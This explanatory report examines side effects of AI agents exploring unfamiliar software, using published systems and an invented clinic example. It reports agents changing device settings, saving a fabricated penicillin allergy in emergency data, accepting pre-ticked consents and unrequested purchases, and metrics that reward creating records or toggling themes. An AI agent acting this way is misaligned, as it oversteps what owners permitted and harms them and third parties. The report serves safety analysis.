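# Side effects of self-directed exploration when AI agents learn new applications

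## What an exploration phase is, and what counts as a side effect

Some AI agents operate ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Before giving such an agent work in an application it knows little about, its developers may let it spend time there opening menus, pressing buttons, watching what happens and saving notes on what each button did. This period is called an exploration phase. Exploration can leave behind changes that the owner of the account the agent was using did not ask for, such as a changed setting, a made-up record among the real ones or a message in a stranger's inbox. These changes are called side effects.

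### How an agent operates software

The agent uses a language model that takes in images as well as text. The model cannot operate a computer directly, so the developer writes a program to carry out its actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for controlling a desktop with Claude, describes the process. The program sends the model a request, and the model replies with an action, such as taking a screenshot or left-clicking at specific pixel coordinates. The program performs the action, sends back the result and waits for the next one. This "agent loop" stops when the model's reply contains no further action or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The model can also type, scroll, drag, press key combinations, hover the pointer and zoom in to read small print. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of screens and actions from one session.

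Operating systems and browsers keep a structured list of the elements on screen, with a name and a role for each, so that screen readers and other assistive software can work. This list is called the accessibility tree, or the view hierarchy on Android. Some agents receive it along with a screenshot. OpenAI's developer documentation covers both screenshots and page text. In its example of page text, a form for making visitor badges reaches the model as a text box labeled "Name" and a button labeled "Create badge".

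A control is anything on the screen that responds to input, such as a button, link, menu or text field. The model receives a control's label and position, but it has to predict what a click will do. Clicking "Create badge" could add a line to a list, or it could print a badge at the front desk and email the host.

### Why an agent explores

A model is good at guessing how to use a popular program largely because its training data included a lot about it. A booking system that a few hundred clinics use may barely appear in that data. Much of what an application can do is also hidden behind menus, dialogs and keyboard shortcuts, so looking more closely at a screenshot does not help much.

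Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, give a rough measure of the difference. Two small agents (7 and 8 billion parameters) completed 36.83% and 47.54% of the tasks in five applications from OSWorld, a benchmark so common that its tasks may already be in the agents' training data. The same agents completed 26.67% and 32.67% of 30 new tasks in Slack, a workplace chat application that several common benchmarks leave out. The gap is only suggestive, because the two sets of tasks may not be equally hard and Yoon and colleagues did not know how much material about Slack the training data contained. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better on the OSWorld tasks, completing 62.66%.

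In the same experiments, an agent working on a spreadsheet task repeated the same three clicks 16 times, using 48 of its 50 steps. After training on material from the manual, and with a plan drawn from it, the agent opened the right dialog with a keyboard shortcut and finished in five steps. The agent had lacked a fact about the application. It can get such facts from a manual, from a demonstration (a recording of a person doing a task) or from exploring.

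*OSExpert* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, reports that agents generalise poorly to interfaces they have not seen and rely on trial and error that often fails. An agent that has not explored an application beforehand will therefore probably do its trial and error during a user's task, in a real account. Exploring first lets the developer choose when and where that trial and error happens.

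### Exploration and deployment

*AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early agent for Android phones, worked in two phases. In the exploration phase, it tried controls, compared the screenshots from before and after each action, and wrote a document on what each control did. In the deployment phase, it consulted the document while doing assigned tasks. Later systems also save maps of screens or procedures, for example, and "notes" here covers all of these.

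Exploration does not always help agents complete more tasks. AppAgent, running on the GPT-4 of 2023, completed 48.9% of tasks without notes from exploration and 73.3% with them. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) measured 74.73% without such notes and 71.44% with them, a difference about as large as the spread between runs.

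For side effects, the important difference between deployment and exploration is what the user has asked for. In deployment, the user wants a particular outcome. If the instruction is to move an appointment to Thursday, the side effects are any changes other than the moved appointment. In exploration, the user has asked for no particular outcome, so every lasting change is a side effect.

An agent may also be given a task during exploration. AppAgent received one to steer it towards the parts of the application that matter, and it stopped exploring when it had finished the task. But this is a practice task, so if the agent sends an email to learn how sending works, nobody wanted the email. Other designs have no task. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) starts from random exploration and then uses the record to infer what the software can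 do. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), an agent with neither an instruction nor a document to follow is prompted to choose a conservative action, such as opening a menu or scrolling a panel.

A state-changing action alters stored data, settings or something outside the application. Moving between screens does not count. A change can be a side effect even if it does no harm, so a test record that everyone tolerates is still a mild side effect. This remains true when the owner has given the agent permission to explore, because the owner agreed to let it look around but did not ask for the records it creates.

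### Where the two ideas come from

Researchers described both side effects and unsafe exploration before agents of this kind existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated negative side effects with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and therefore knocks over a vase in its path. Designers cannot list in advance everything such a robot should avoid damaging. The paper treats "safe exploration" as a separate problem. A learning agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand, and some of those consequences are permanent. One remedy the paper discusses is to let the agent explore only where it can recover from even the worst action. Later work built on this. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) mentions a simulated test from the AI Safety Gridworlds in which an agent must reach a location without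 irreversibly changing its surroundings, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) touches on side effects during exploration among its directions for future research.

Amodei and colleagues suggest counting side effects by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. Penalising every difference from the starting state would blame the agent for things that other people did. The passive baseline is easier to imagine in software than in robotics, because an agent that is not running does nothing. If a patient books a visit online while an agent is exploring the clinic's calendar, the new booking is not a side effect.

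### An invented example: the clinic

A hypothetical small clinic has an appointment-booking application with 60 controls. The receptionist uses it on a tablet, the application's provider stores the appointments on its own computers, and patients can see free slots on a public page.

| What the controls do | Number | Which controls |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate or display | 42 | Day, week and month views, search, sorting, opening a record, help pages and the like |
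| Change data that someone can change back | 12 | On the tablet: alert sound, text size, saved filters. In the account: appointment time, length, room, practitioner, arrival status, appointment note, patient's phone number, opening hours, wording of reminders |
| Send, pay, publish or delete for good | 6 | Text a reminder to one patient, message all patients, charge a deposit, publish free slots, delete a patient record, discard drafts that exist only on the tablet |

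An agent that used only the 42 controls that don't change state would be doing read-only inspection, which means learning about an application from what it displays, without taking any state-changing action. Opening a record leaves no trace in the invented application, though it may in a real one. An agent that pressed each of the 60 controls once and completed whatever they started would take 18 state-changing actions, six of them permanent.

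Suppose instead that the agent pressed controls at random, with all 60 equally likely each time. The chance of avoiding all six permanent ones in *n* presses is 0.9 to the power *n*, or about 35% after 10 presses and about 1.5% after 40, the number of steps AppAgent had for exploring. Real agents do not press at random, and a stray click usually has to be followed by a menu choice or a confirmation before it deletes a record. Still, if a tenth of the controls are permanent and nothing steers the agent away from them, an accident is nearly certain in a short session.

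### Where a change sits

A change can sit in three places, and the place largely decides who is able to undo it.

The first is the device, meaning the phone, computer or virtual machine that the agent operates. It holds the clinic's text size setting and the unsent drafts. A developer who has saved a snapshot, a copy of the device's whole state, can restore it and undo everything the agent did on the device.

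Server-side state is data that the provider keeps on its own computers, such as appointments and phone numbers. Restoring the tablet from a snapshot does not change this data. When the application reconnects, it still shows the appointment where the agent left it. This is one reason to explore with a disposable account, which is made only for testing and has no real data or contacts.

Changes can also affect other people. A reminder text is on the patient's phone, and the deposit has left the patient's bank account. The developer can't directly reverse these changes, and usually the provider can't either. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in classifying the consequences of actions in phone applications. The category "impact on other users" was added, separate from impact on the user, during workshops with 12 experts from a large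 technology company. Examples include sharing a contact's information without consent.

The screen often doesn't show where a change took effect. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), a benchmark in which agents explore an application and then rebuild it, notes the difficulty that the same on-screen change may reflect local interface state, shared data, input validation or persistent storage. If a clinic's receptionist picks a different colour for cancelled visits, the calendar looks the same whether the colour changed on one tablet or for the whole staff. Similarly, *ScreenSearch* (2026) notes that near-identical screens can differ in permissions, login status or pending events. Some effects never appear on the screen. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues mention a garden watering system that a person switches off by phone; if the command fails, the person may not find out until the water bill arrives.

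One press can also affect all three places. In many real booking systems, moving an appointment updates the tablet, changes the record on the server and sends the patient a notice. In the invented clinic, only controls labeled as sending messages do so, which may make it safer to explore than real software.

### How far a change can be undone

The other question about a side effect is what it takes to get rid of it. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

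- A reversible change is one that the agent or the user can put back completely from inside the application, in a step or two. Choosing another room for an appointment is like this, provided someone knows which room it was.
- A change is repairable at a cost when putting it right takes somebody's time or money. If the agent overwrites a patient's phone number and the application keeps no old values, the receptionist has to look for it on a paper form.
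- An irreversible action is one whose effect the user cannot fully take back. The six controls in the clinic's last group are all of this grade.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly propose sorting the actions of agents that type commands into reading, recoverable and destructive. They also describe a failure in which an agent that works through the screen treats "Confirm Delete" exactly like "Next".

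Zhang, Schoop and colleagues use five grades of reversibility, which help show why a single label can mislead. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. For example, a messaging application may let the sender retract a message within two minutes. For other actions, reversibility depends on the stage. An order is easy to cancel before it ships, but afterwards the user has to return it. Their last grade includes an account that only customer service can restore. This report also counts that as irreversible, because the user cannot restore the account alone.

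An action can leave something behind even after it is undone. A document editor may restore the old text but keep the edit in its history, and a cancelled order may produce a confirmation email. If "cannot fully take back" is read strictly, nearly every action is irreversible, because most applications log something. It seems more sensible to count a leftover only when somebody will act on it. A log entry that nobody opens is harmless, but the same entry is contamination if it is counted in the clinic's statistics on rescheduled visits. Contamination is the general word for leftover records, settings or history that mislead later users, agents or measurements.

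People often disagree on these grades. When Zhang, Schoop and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators label recorded phone actions, the pairs agreed on reversibility 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for how serious the action was overall. Five options leave more room for disagreement than three, and annotators who see only screenshots have to guess what happens behind them. An exploring agent has to guess in much the same way, so its label of "reversible" is an estimate.

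Even a correct label helps only if somebody notices the change. A workshop participant had once accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning application. She did not notice straight away, and the change affected her learning for a good while. An agent that has pressed dozens of controls can leave several such changes behind, and unless it recorded the old values, the owner has to find out that something changed and what it was before.

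## How agents explore an unfamiliar application, step by step

An exploring agent repeatedly picks a control, uses it, compares the new screen with the old one and records what it finds. Published designs differ mostly in how the agent picks the next control and how it returns to a familiar screen after a wrong step. The method of return matters a great deal for side effects, because most methods don't undo saved changes.

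### AppAgent: exploring with a practice task

In AppAgent (Zhang et al., 2023), the model receives a screenshot of the phone and a file listing the interactive elements. The program draws a number over each element, so the model can reply "tap 5" instead of guessing coordinates. The agent has six actions: tap, press for one second, swipe, type text, go Back, and exit. It can tap any of the controls, including Send, and has no undo action.

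An exploration run goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the agent a practice task.
2. The model chooses an action and the program performs it.
3. The model compares the screenshots from before and after, and writes an entry on the control or revises the existing one.
4. If the new page looks unrelated to the application's main purpose, as an advertisement would, the agent presses Back.
5. The run ends when the agent completes the task or reaches 40 steps.

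An agent that follows a practice task uses fewer controls than one that tries every menu in order, but the controls it uses often have consequences. The test applications included Gmail, Telegram, Twitter and the shopping app Temu. If the clinic's developer sets the practice task "remind a patient of tomorrow's visit", the agent goes straight to one of the six controls with permanent effects.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the two phases in *AppAgent v2* and ran the agent on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. They added text recognition and object detection so the agent could press things missing from Android's own list of elements, such as buttons inside games and video players. The agent could also return to the home screen, wait for a page to load, and stop.

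The main change to exploration was a reflection step after each action. The model judges whether the action served the practice task. If it did, the agent documents the control and carries on. If the action was completely irrelevant, the agent goes back and adds it to a "useless list", which the model sees from then on.

This test checks only relevance, and an irrelevant action can still do damage. Suppose the agent is learning to search for a patient and accidentally switches off the tablet's alert sound. The reflection step would list the tap as useless and the agent would go back, but the sound would stay off. The deployment notes would probably not mention the switch, because they include only useful actions. Li and colleagues did build a safety check that hands control to the user when the next step involves a password, a payment or other private matters, but they describe it as part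 of the deployment phase, when a user is there to take over.

### Back leaves the screen, undo reverses the change

Both versions of AppAgent use Android's Back button to recover from a wrong page. Li and colleagues define Back as a return to "the previous UI state", which is accurate but covers only the user interface (UI).

Suppose the agent opens a 10:00 appointment in the clinic's application, changes the time to 11:00 and taps Save. The tablet sends the new time to the provider's server, and an advertisement for the paid version of the application appears. The agent decides that the advertisement is irrelevant and presses Back until it returns to the calendar where it started. The appointment is still set for 11:00, but the application doesn't notify the patient of the change, so the patient will arrive at 10:00.

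To reverse the change, the agent has to reopen the appointment, enter 10:00 and save again. It needs the old value, which it may have only in an earlier screenshot. Some applications offer an undo command, which reverses the latest edit wherever the user is in the application. But undo usually covers only edits to a document or record, may stop working once the application closes, and can't recall a text message.

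If the agent presses Back before tapping Save, most forms discard what it typed. Some applications, however, save a page automatically when the user leaves it, so pressing Back stores the change. An agent that has typed anything should therefore look at the record again after going back.

### OSExpert: restarting and replaying

*OSExpert*, from March 2026, aims to find every basic function of an application, without a practice task. It returns to earlier points by restarting the application and repeating its own steps instead of relying on Back.

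A planning model first looks at the opening screen, guesses what kind of files the program handles and decides whether it needs a sample file, such as a short text or a two-column table. The agent then makes a few shallow clicks to see how the menus nest and lists the top-level controls. Its prompts restrict it to the application's own window and exclude elements such as the system clock and notifications. It can click, hover, type and drag, or use ready-made sequences of actions for precise work such as tracing an outline in a picture.

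Each control on the list becomes an entry on a stack, a list from which the program always takes the most recent addition. An entry holds a plan for what to try next and the exact actions that lead to that point. The program then repeats this loop until the stack is empty:

1. Take the top entry off the stack.
2. Reset the application and replay the entry's stored actions.
3. Carry out the next step of the plan.
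4. Have a feedback model compare the screens from before and after, and classify the outcome.

There are three possible outcomes:

- **Continue** means that the step worked and there is more to explore from here. Opening the File menu is an example. The program adds an entry to the stack for each new option worth trying.
- **Final** means that the agent has completed a function, such as making text bold. The program stores the plan and actions as a skill.
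- **Error** means that the plan or the clicks were wrong. The entry goes back on the stack with a critique attached.

The agent takes the newest entry first, so it follows one menu to the bottom before trying the next (a depth-first search). It visited 415 points in a small text editor built for the study and 721 in the image editor GIMP, even though it was limited to a few of GIMP's menus and common tools.

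The feedback model's instructions affect how many changes the agent makes. In one of their examples, the agent finishes a function by opening the "Save As" window, choosing a name and confirming. Opening the window alone would count as "continue". So the agent learns a function by carrying it out, and a complete search of the clinic's application would charge a deposit and delete a patient record.

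On an ordinary desktop program, a reset that restores the files can erase all this. But one of the six test applications, Tableau Public, runs on the web, and a restart on the agent's side would not remove anything the agent had saved to Tableau Public's servers. Replaying actions can then repeat a change. Suppose the agent texts a reminder to a patient, and the next page offers five more links. If the feedback model outputs "continue", the program creates five entries, each of which contains the actions that sent the text. Restarting the tablet does not unsend the first text, and replaying the five entries sends five more, so the patient receives six reminders.

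Mistakes can repeat in the same way. After an error, the pseudocode returns an entry to the stack that includes the failed actions, so the next attempt replays the mistake before trying to correct it. The paper's text limits the number of retries, to four in the experiments, but the printed pseudocode resets the retry counter to zero every time it takes an entry off the stack, so the limit would never take effect. Anyone implementing the search from the pseudocode should fix this before running it on an application with server-side state.

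*OSExpert* also discusses breadth-first search, which tries all the shallow options before any deep ones. It prefers depth-first search because the agent finishes some functions early, and these are useful even if the run stops halfway. Breadth-first search would probably be better for limiting side effects, because an agent stopped halfway has spent more of its time opening menus and less of it completing the actions they offer.

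### AUTO-Explorer: clicking whatever is new

*AUTO-Explorer* (Guo, Gao and Shou, 2025) collects labeled screenshots for training other models, so its explorer doesn't need notes on what controls do. The explorer starts by clicking a random button that it has not clicked before. It compares the names of the elements on screen before and after the click, then clicks one of the new elements at random. It repeats this until a click reveals nothing new, then starts again from the initial screen with another button. Exploration ends when there are no buttons left to try.

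In the tests, each explorer performed 500 actions, including clicks, drags and scrolls, in each of ten environments. These were Windows programs, such as PowerPoint and the video editor Premiere Pro, and several kinds of website. AUTO-Explorer collected 1.85 times as many examples as a random walk that used the same method for reading the screen.

A component that Guo and colleagues call the critic halts the explorer's current sequence when an error or warning window appears, or when an action changes nothing on screen, and it records the steps that led there. Halting does not undo the steps already taken. One of the two sample runs they illustrate modified a PowerPoint animation, and the other created a new Premiere Pro project, which is fine in a program opened for exploration.

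In the clinic, the rule about new elements could go wrong in two places. Publishing free slots may change nothing on the tablet, because the slots appear on the public page. The explorer would then treat a permanent action as a dead end. Deleting a patient record would probably open a window with "Delete" and "Cancel" buttons. If the critic recognises the window as a warning, the sequence stops before any damage. Otherwise, both buttons count as new, and the explorer presses one at random.

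### ScreenSearch: novelty and ambiguity

*ScreenSearch* (May 2026) also looks for new screens, using many virtual machines at once. The machines share a graph in which each point is a screen, or a group of nearly identical screens, and each link is an action that led from one to another. The agents may click and type only on elements of the application they are exploring. When a click opens something else, such as a system dialog or another program, the system logs it separately. This happened 43 times in 5,524 machine-hours across 11 applications.

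After each action, the system calculates a reward:

reward = (1 if the screen is new) + (1 if the link is new) + max(0, *u*(old screen) − *u*(new screen))

A new screen always comes with a new link, so it earns 2. The quantity *u* measures ambiguity, meaning how often the same action on what looks like the same screen has led to different results. For each action, the system calculates the entropy of the outcomes, scaled so that 0 means always the same result and 1 means an even spread. It averages these over all the actions tried on the screen, weighting each by how often agents tried it, to get *D*. Then

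*u* = *ρD* + (1 − *ρ*) × 0.5, where *ρ* = *n* / (*n* + 20)

and *n* is the number of tries on that screen. An untested screen gets 0.5, and evidence gradually pulls the value towards *D*. Suppose agents have pressed one button 20 times on the same-looking screen, with one result ten times and another result the other ten. Then *D* is 1, *ρ* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.75. If the result had always been the same, *u* would be 0.25. Moving from the first screen to the second adds 0.5 to the reward.

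To choose an action, the system adds each action's average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as agents try that action more often. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use a similar rule while simulating many moves ahead. *ScreenSearch* simulates nothing and takes one real action at a time, so, according to its limitations section, it can't reason about a sequence of steps that ends in something irreversible.

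This rule found an average of 1.573 new screens per run, compared with 0.100 for always taking the action that looked most promising in advance. The runs began from 150 starting points in three applications and lasted 50 actions each. The starting points were hard because much of the area around them was already in the graph. Agents rewarded for ambiguity as well as novelty were 8.9% better at discovering screens than agents rewarded for novelty alone, but they found fewer new links.

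The system treats typing "hello" and typing "world" into the same field as different actions. Each can earn the reward for a new link, which favours changing data. This is harmless in an empty Notepad window, but in the clinic's phone number field, the agent could earn the reward for every invented number it types.

*ScreenSearch* has no special response to a mistake within a run. Each run starts from a clean snapshot, so changes inside the machine last until the run ends. For use outside a sandbox, it recommends explicit authorisation and a gate in front of irreversible actions.

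A small experiment in the same work shows the value of a real undo. The researchers set up Notepad windows that looked identical but had either "alpha" or "beta" on the clipboard, and the agent later had to type the matching word. Without more information, it was right half the time. When it first pressed Paste, saw the word and pressed Undo, it was right in all 20 runs. Opening and closing the File menu also left the window unchanged but revealed nothing about the clipboard, and accuracy stayed at 50%. An agent can learn some facts about an application only by changing something, and in this case Undo reversed the change.

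### Scoring exploration, and what the score encourages

Developers also need a way to compare explorers. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) introduces UIExplore-Bench, a benchmark that runs on a private copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track problems with it. An agent gets 2,000 actions. The benchmark counts the distinct functions the agent is shown, whether or not it uses them. All links to individual projects, for example, count as one function. This count is then divided by the average for three people who each explored the site for an hour. They averaged 2,382 functions when the count included everything in the page's underlying structure, and 1,606 when it included only what was visible on screen.

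The benchmark has three starting conditions. "Abundant" is a site full of projects, "Moderate" has users but no projects, and "Sparse" has neither. The human hour took place in the abundant condition, and the table gives scores for all three conditions as percentages of the human result.

| Agent | Abundant | Moderate | Sparse | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicks, with page structure | 44.1 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
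| Following links breadth-first, with page structure | 89.5 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 41.9 |
| UIExplore-AlGo, with page structure | 80.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| UIExplore-AlGo, screenshots only | 59.3 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

Nica and colleagues designed the agent UIExplore-AlGo, in which GPT-4o proposes larger steps such as "create project" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the clicking. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably score higher. Each figure in the table comes from a single run. When Nica and colleagues ran the screenshot version three times in the moderate condition, one run did no better than simple baselines because it failed three times to create a project.

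This failure suggests that counting functions pushes agents towards state-changing controls when the account is empty. In the abundant condition, a program that only follows links and fills in no forms came within about 10% of the human hour, so an agent can score well there almost entirely by moving between pages. In the sparse condition, the same program reached 5.8%, because most functions appear only after somebody has registered a user or created a project. An agent has to create things to score well there. In a copy of the clinic's application with no patient records, an agent with this goal would have good reason to invent patients.

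The instructions to UIExplore-AlGo add to the pressure by telling the model to prefer composite tasks, such as submitting a registration form, over single clicks. They also tell it to include an action for each type of icon, even when it does not know what the icon does.

Other exploration measures would give agents a stronger incentive to change the application. A secondary measure in the same benchmark divides the number of distinct functions the agent has used by the number of steps it has taken, so an agent gets no credit for only looking at a control. Nica and colleagues also criticise a measure from an earlier agent, GUI-Bee, which counts pages as different when their underlying structure differs. Changing GitLab's colour theme alters the structure of every page, so they expect agents to switch themes often to get credit for the whole site again. Their argument is sound, but it is a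 prediction, and none of these measures counts the projects, users or settings that an agent leaves behind.

Nica and colleagues also built in some safeguards. Agents can click, fill in forms, press keys and go directly to a page's address. An agent that follows a link to an outside site or tries to upload a file is sent to a boundary page, which has instructions to treat the action as successful and a way back. In the two conditions that start with a user already logged in, agents cannot log out. They can create and edit things inside GitLab without restriction, and the changes persist for the whole run.

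After a failed click, the agent looks at the new page and tries again, or reports that the step is infeasible. To return to a promising page, it goes directly to the page's address. Nica and colleagues note that this may not restore the page exactly, because text typed into a form may be lost. A project the agent had already created would still be there.

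## What exploration changes in accounts, devices and other people's data

Exploration scores measure what an agent finds, so most evidence about what it changes comes from researchers' passing remarks. The most detailed are in *GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that explores phones and desktop computers to produce training examples for other agents. The system changed device settings in ways that broke its own later sessions, and in one run it saved an invented allergy in a device's emergency medical information.

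### How GUI-ReWalk explores

GUI-ReWalk starts in a randomly chosen application and goes through a cycle:

1. It takes a random walk. The program picks a type of action, with all available types equally likely, and then a random element to use it on. If the action is typing, a language model writes text that suits the field.
2. The language model looks at the screen where the walk ended, infers a task that a user might do there, and carries it out.
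3. The model proposes a related task in another application, and the cycle starts again there with a shorter random walk.

After each stage, the model also reviews the recorded steps and describes them as instructions. The resulting dataset has more than 50,000 tasks with an average of 22.5 steps. Lin and colleagues used it to train a model, whereas AppAgent writes notes for its own later use. But GUI-ReWalk's random walk also presses unfamiliar controls, so it can cause the same changes.

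### Airplane mode

Lin and colleagues list "system-level side effects" among the limitations of their work. During random walks or the goal-directed steps that followed, the system could turn on airplane mode or cut off particular applications from the network, which prevented later sessions from continuing. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem and report that it reduced the amount of usable data, but they do not say how often it occurred.

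An agent that explores the Settings application can damage sessions in applications it has not opened yet. It may also draw wrong conclusions about those applications. For example, if it tries a search button while the phone is offline, it could note that the button shows an error message, which would be wrong once somebody restored the connection.

On the clinic's tablet, the booking application might keep showing the last calendar it downloaded. The receptionist would not see new online bookings and could double-book a slot. Airplane mode usually puts an icon at the top of the screen, so somebody would probably find the cause quickly. A network restriction on one application is harder to spot because everything else on the tablet still works.

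Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in agents that type commands. Background processes, file locks and other conditions do not appear on screen by default, so an agent that loses track of its accumulated side effects will issue commands that can no longer work.

### The penicillin entry

The agent made the medical entry during a run that began on the "Your Information" page of the Settings app. It looked at the device details, returned to the main settings menu and opened the emergency information section. There it opened the allergy editor, typed "Penicillin Allergy" and saved it.

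Lin and colleagues present this run as a useful "corner case" because logs of ordinary users seldom contain such a sequence. It probably is useful as training data, since a person might well ask an agent to fill in their allergies, and an agent that has seen the steps is more likely to manage it. The recording is coherent and ends in a completed task, so a filter for high-quality recordings would be unlikely to reject it.

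Lin and colleagues generated their data in what they call a controlled environment and do not discuss what the entry would mean on a real owner's phone, so what follows is inference. Many phones let anyone read the emergency information from the lock screen, so that an ambulance crew can check an unconscious person's allergies. If a crew or hospital believed the entry, they would avoid penicillin and choose another antibiotic, which might work less well. If the agent had overwritten an existing entry, the owner's real allergy would be missing from the phone, which could be far more dangerous.

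This change is reversible in the grades used earlier, since the owner can delete the entry in a few seconds. But most people rarely open that page, and nothing else on the phone would look different. The language model's skill at writing suitable text also makes the entry harder to recognise as a mistake. An owner would recognise "asdf" in the allergy field as junk, but could think a relative or a doctor had entered "Penicillin Allergy".

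### What the precautions covered

Lin and colleagues tried to keep the system away from login pages, and discarded the recordings of runs that reached them anyway, to protect privacy and avoid exposing credentials. They also restricted the tasks the language model could propose. The main instructions rule out messaging, emailing, posting to social media, sharing content, and anything that requires a login, a change of account or a permission setting.

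Discarding a recording does not undo changes on the device. If a walk changes a setting and then reaches a login page, the recording disappears from the dataset but the setting stays changed. Airplane mode carried over into later sessions, so the device evidently did not return to a clean state after every run.

The restrictions on tasks apply to what the language model proposes but not to the random walk, for which Lin and colleagues describe no list of forbidden controls. A random walk through a messaging application could press Send. The instructions also differ between stages. The prompt for moving to another application lists Message and Settings among the possible destinations. It prohibits login, sharing and granting permissions but does not mention sending messages.

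Lin and colleagues document only on-device changes. This may be partly because they excluded tasks that require being logged in, which are the most likely to change server-side state.

### Kinds of change and the evidence for them

The table sorts the possible changes by the evidence for them. "Documented" means researchers reported the change in their own runs. "Mechanism" means the change follows from how applications normally work, but this report cites no case of it. Changes marked "Mechanism" are not necessarily rare.

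| Kind of change | How it can arise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test records, drafts and files | The agent saves a form or leaves a half-written message | Documented for records; mechanism for drafts and files |
| Changed settings | The agent presses a switch to see what it does | Documented |
| Granted permissions | The agent presses "Allow" to get past a pop-up | Mechanism |
| Messages marked as read | The agent opens a message | Mechanism |
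| Search and recommendation history | The agent searches, scrolls or plays a video | Researchers' remark about human users |
| Consents, subscriptions and extra purchases | The agent leaves a pre-ticked box as it is | Documented in assigned tasks on mock websites, but not in exploration |
| Notices to other people | The agent completes a send, share or invite function | Mechanism |
| Locked accounts | The agent enters invented passwords, or the provider detects automation | Mechanism |
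| Copies of private data | The agent saves screenshots of real records | Researchers' warning |

**Records, drafts and files.** The documented case is the allergy entry. In the GitLab benchmark of Nica and colleagues, agents also had many chances to create projects, issues and files, but only in a private copy of the site. Many email applications save an unfinished message when the user leaves the page, so an agent that opens a new message, types a few words and presses Back may leave a draft without deciding to save one. If someone later asks the agent to "send the draft to Dr Lee", there may be two drafts to choose from.

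Files can pile up in a similar way. The agent in *OSExpert* learns a function by carrying it out, so learning an export option would produce a file. GUI-ReWalk may download files, because its instructions suggest replacing a failed task with a related one. For a failed file search, the example is to find a website or application from which to download the file. GUI-ReWalk can also install new applications when a task calls for them.

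Leftover records can also disrupt exploration. In *LLM-Explorer*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out that a contact list looks different each time somebody adds or edits a contact, so an explorer that treats each version as a new screen can get stuck in a loop. They discuss this as an efficiency problem. An explorer that adds contacts itself would create the same problem and leave the owner with more invented contacts to delete.

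**Permissions.** A permission pop-up for the camera or contacts blocks the screen behind it. An exploring agent has to respond to reach new screens, and pressing "Allow" is often the easiest way to continue. The permission then usually lasts until someone revokes it.

**Read marks.** Opening a message normally marks it as read, and some applications also notify the sender. A receptionist who uses unread messages as a to-do list could miss a patient's question if an agent opens it first.

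Searching and scrolling can change what an application recommends. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues mention that scrolling through social media might alter a person's future feed, but they exclude this from their classification because it covers only the direct results of deliberate actions, such as pressing a confirm button. A safety check built on that classification would treat scrolling as harmless. That seems right for a single scroll, but an agent that spends hours in the owner's video application could change the recommendations for weeks.

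*Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the only exploration design covered here that limits traces such as viewing history, though it does so to save steps. Its explorer ran on real phones in 20 live Chinese applications, including the shopping application Taobao and the video site Bilibili. It opens only two items from a list of similar ones, such as videos, and skips anything it recognises as an advertisement, so it should leave a shorter viewing history than an explorer that opens everything.

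**Consents and purchases.** The evidence here comes from agents with assigned tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on mock websites that contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes. Four of the agents combined a general language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with software for controlling a browser. All four left a pre-ticked data-sharing box ticked and checked out with an item that the site had added to the cart without being asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 mentioned the ticked box in their written reasoning but still left it alone. The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped at the box and asked the user. Only a third of people working alone avoided the pre-ticked box.

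It is unclear how far these results apply to exploration or to newer models. Tang and colleagues attribute them to the agents' focus on finishing the task, which led the agents to skip any correction that took extra steps. An agent without a task has no such reason to hurry and might untick the box to see what happens. But unticking a box rarely opens a new screen, so an agent rewarded for finding new screens would gain more by pressing "Continue". Stopping to ask helps only if someone is there to answer, and exploration often runs unattended.

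**Notices to other people.** The ban on communication tasks in GUI-ReWalk suggests that Lin and colleagues foresaw that agents could message other people while exploring, although they report no case of it. AppAgent (2023) explored Gmail and Telegram, and its developers mention no safeguards for the accounts. They argue that operating a phone through its screen improves security and privacy because the agent needs no deep access to the system. That is true of the phone's internals, but it doesn't protect the owner's contacts, because the agent can still send them messages by tapping Send.

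An agent that keeps entering wrong passwords while exploring could lock its owner out, because many services lock an account after several failed attempts. GUI-ReWalk's walks sometimes ended up on login pages, and its language model, which writes text to suit each field, might invent a password there. A provider might also suspend an account because its activity looks automated. Han and colleagues note that some applications block automation, but they discuss this as an obstacle to reading the screen and report no suspended accounts.

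Han and colleagues warn that screenshots from exploration may contain sensitive information if the agent uses a real personal account. They used controlled devices and test accounts, and they keep their raw screenshots private. In the clinic, an agent that paged through a month of the calendar would collect the names and appointment times of hundreds of patients. This would change nothing in the booking application, but the developer, and possibly the company that runs the model, would then hold copies of the records. Deleting the agent's test records afterwards would not remove these copies.

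### The missing counts

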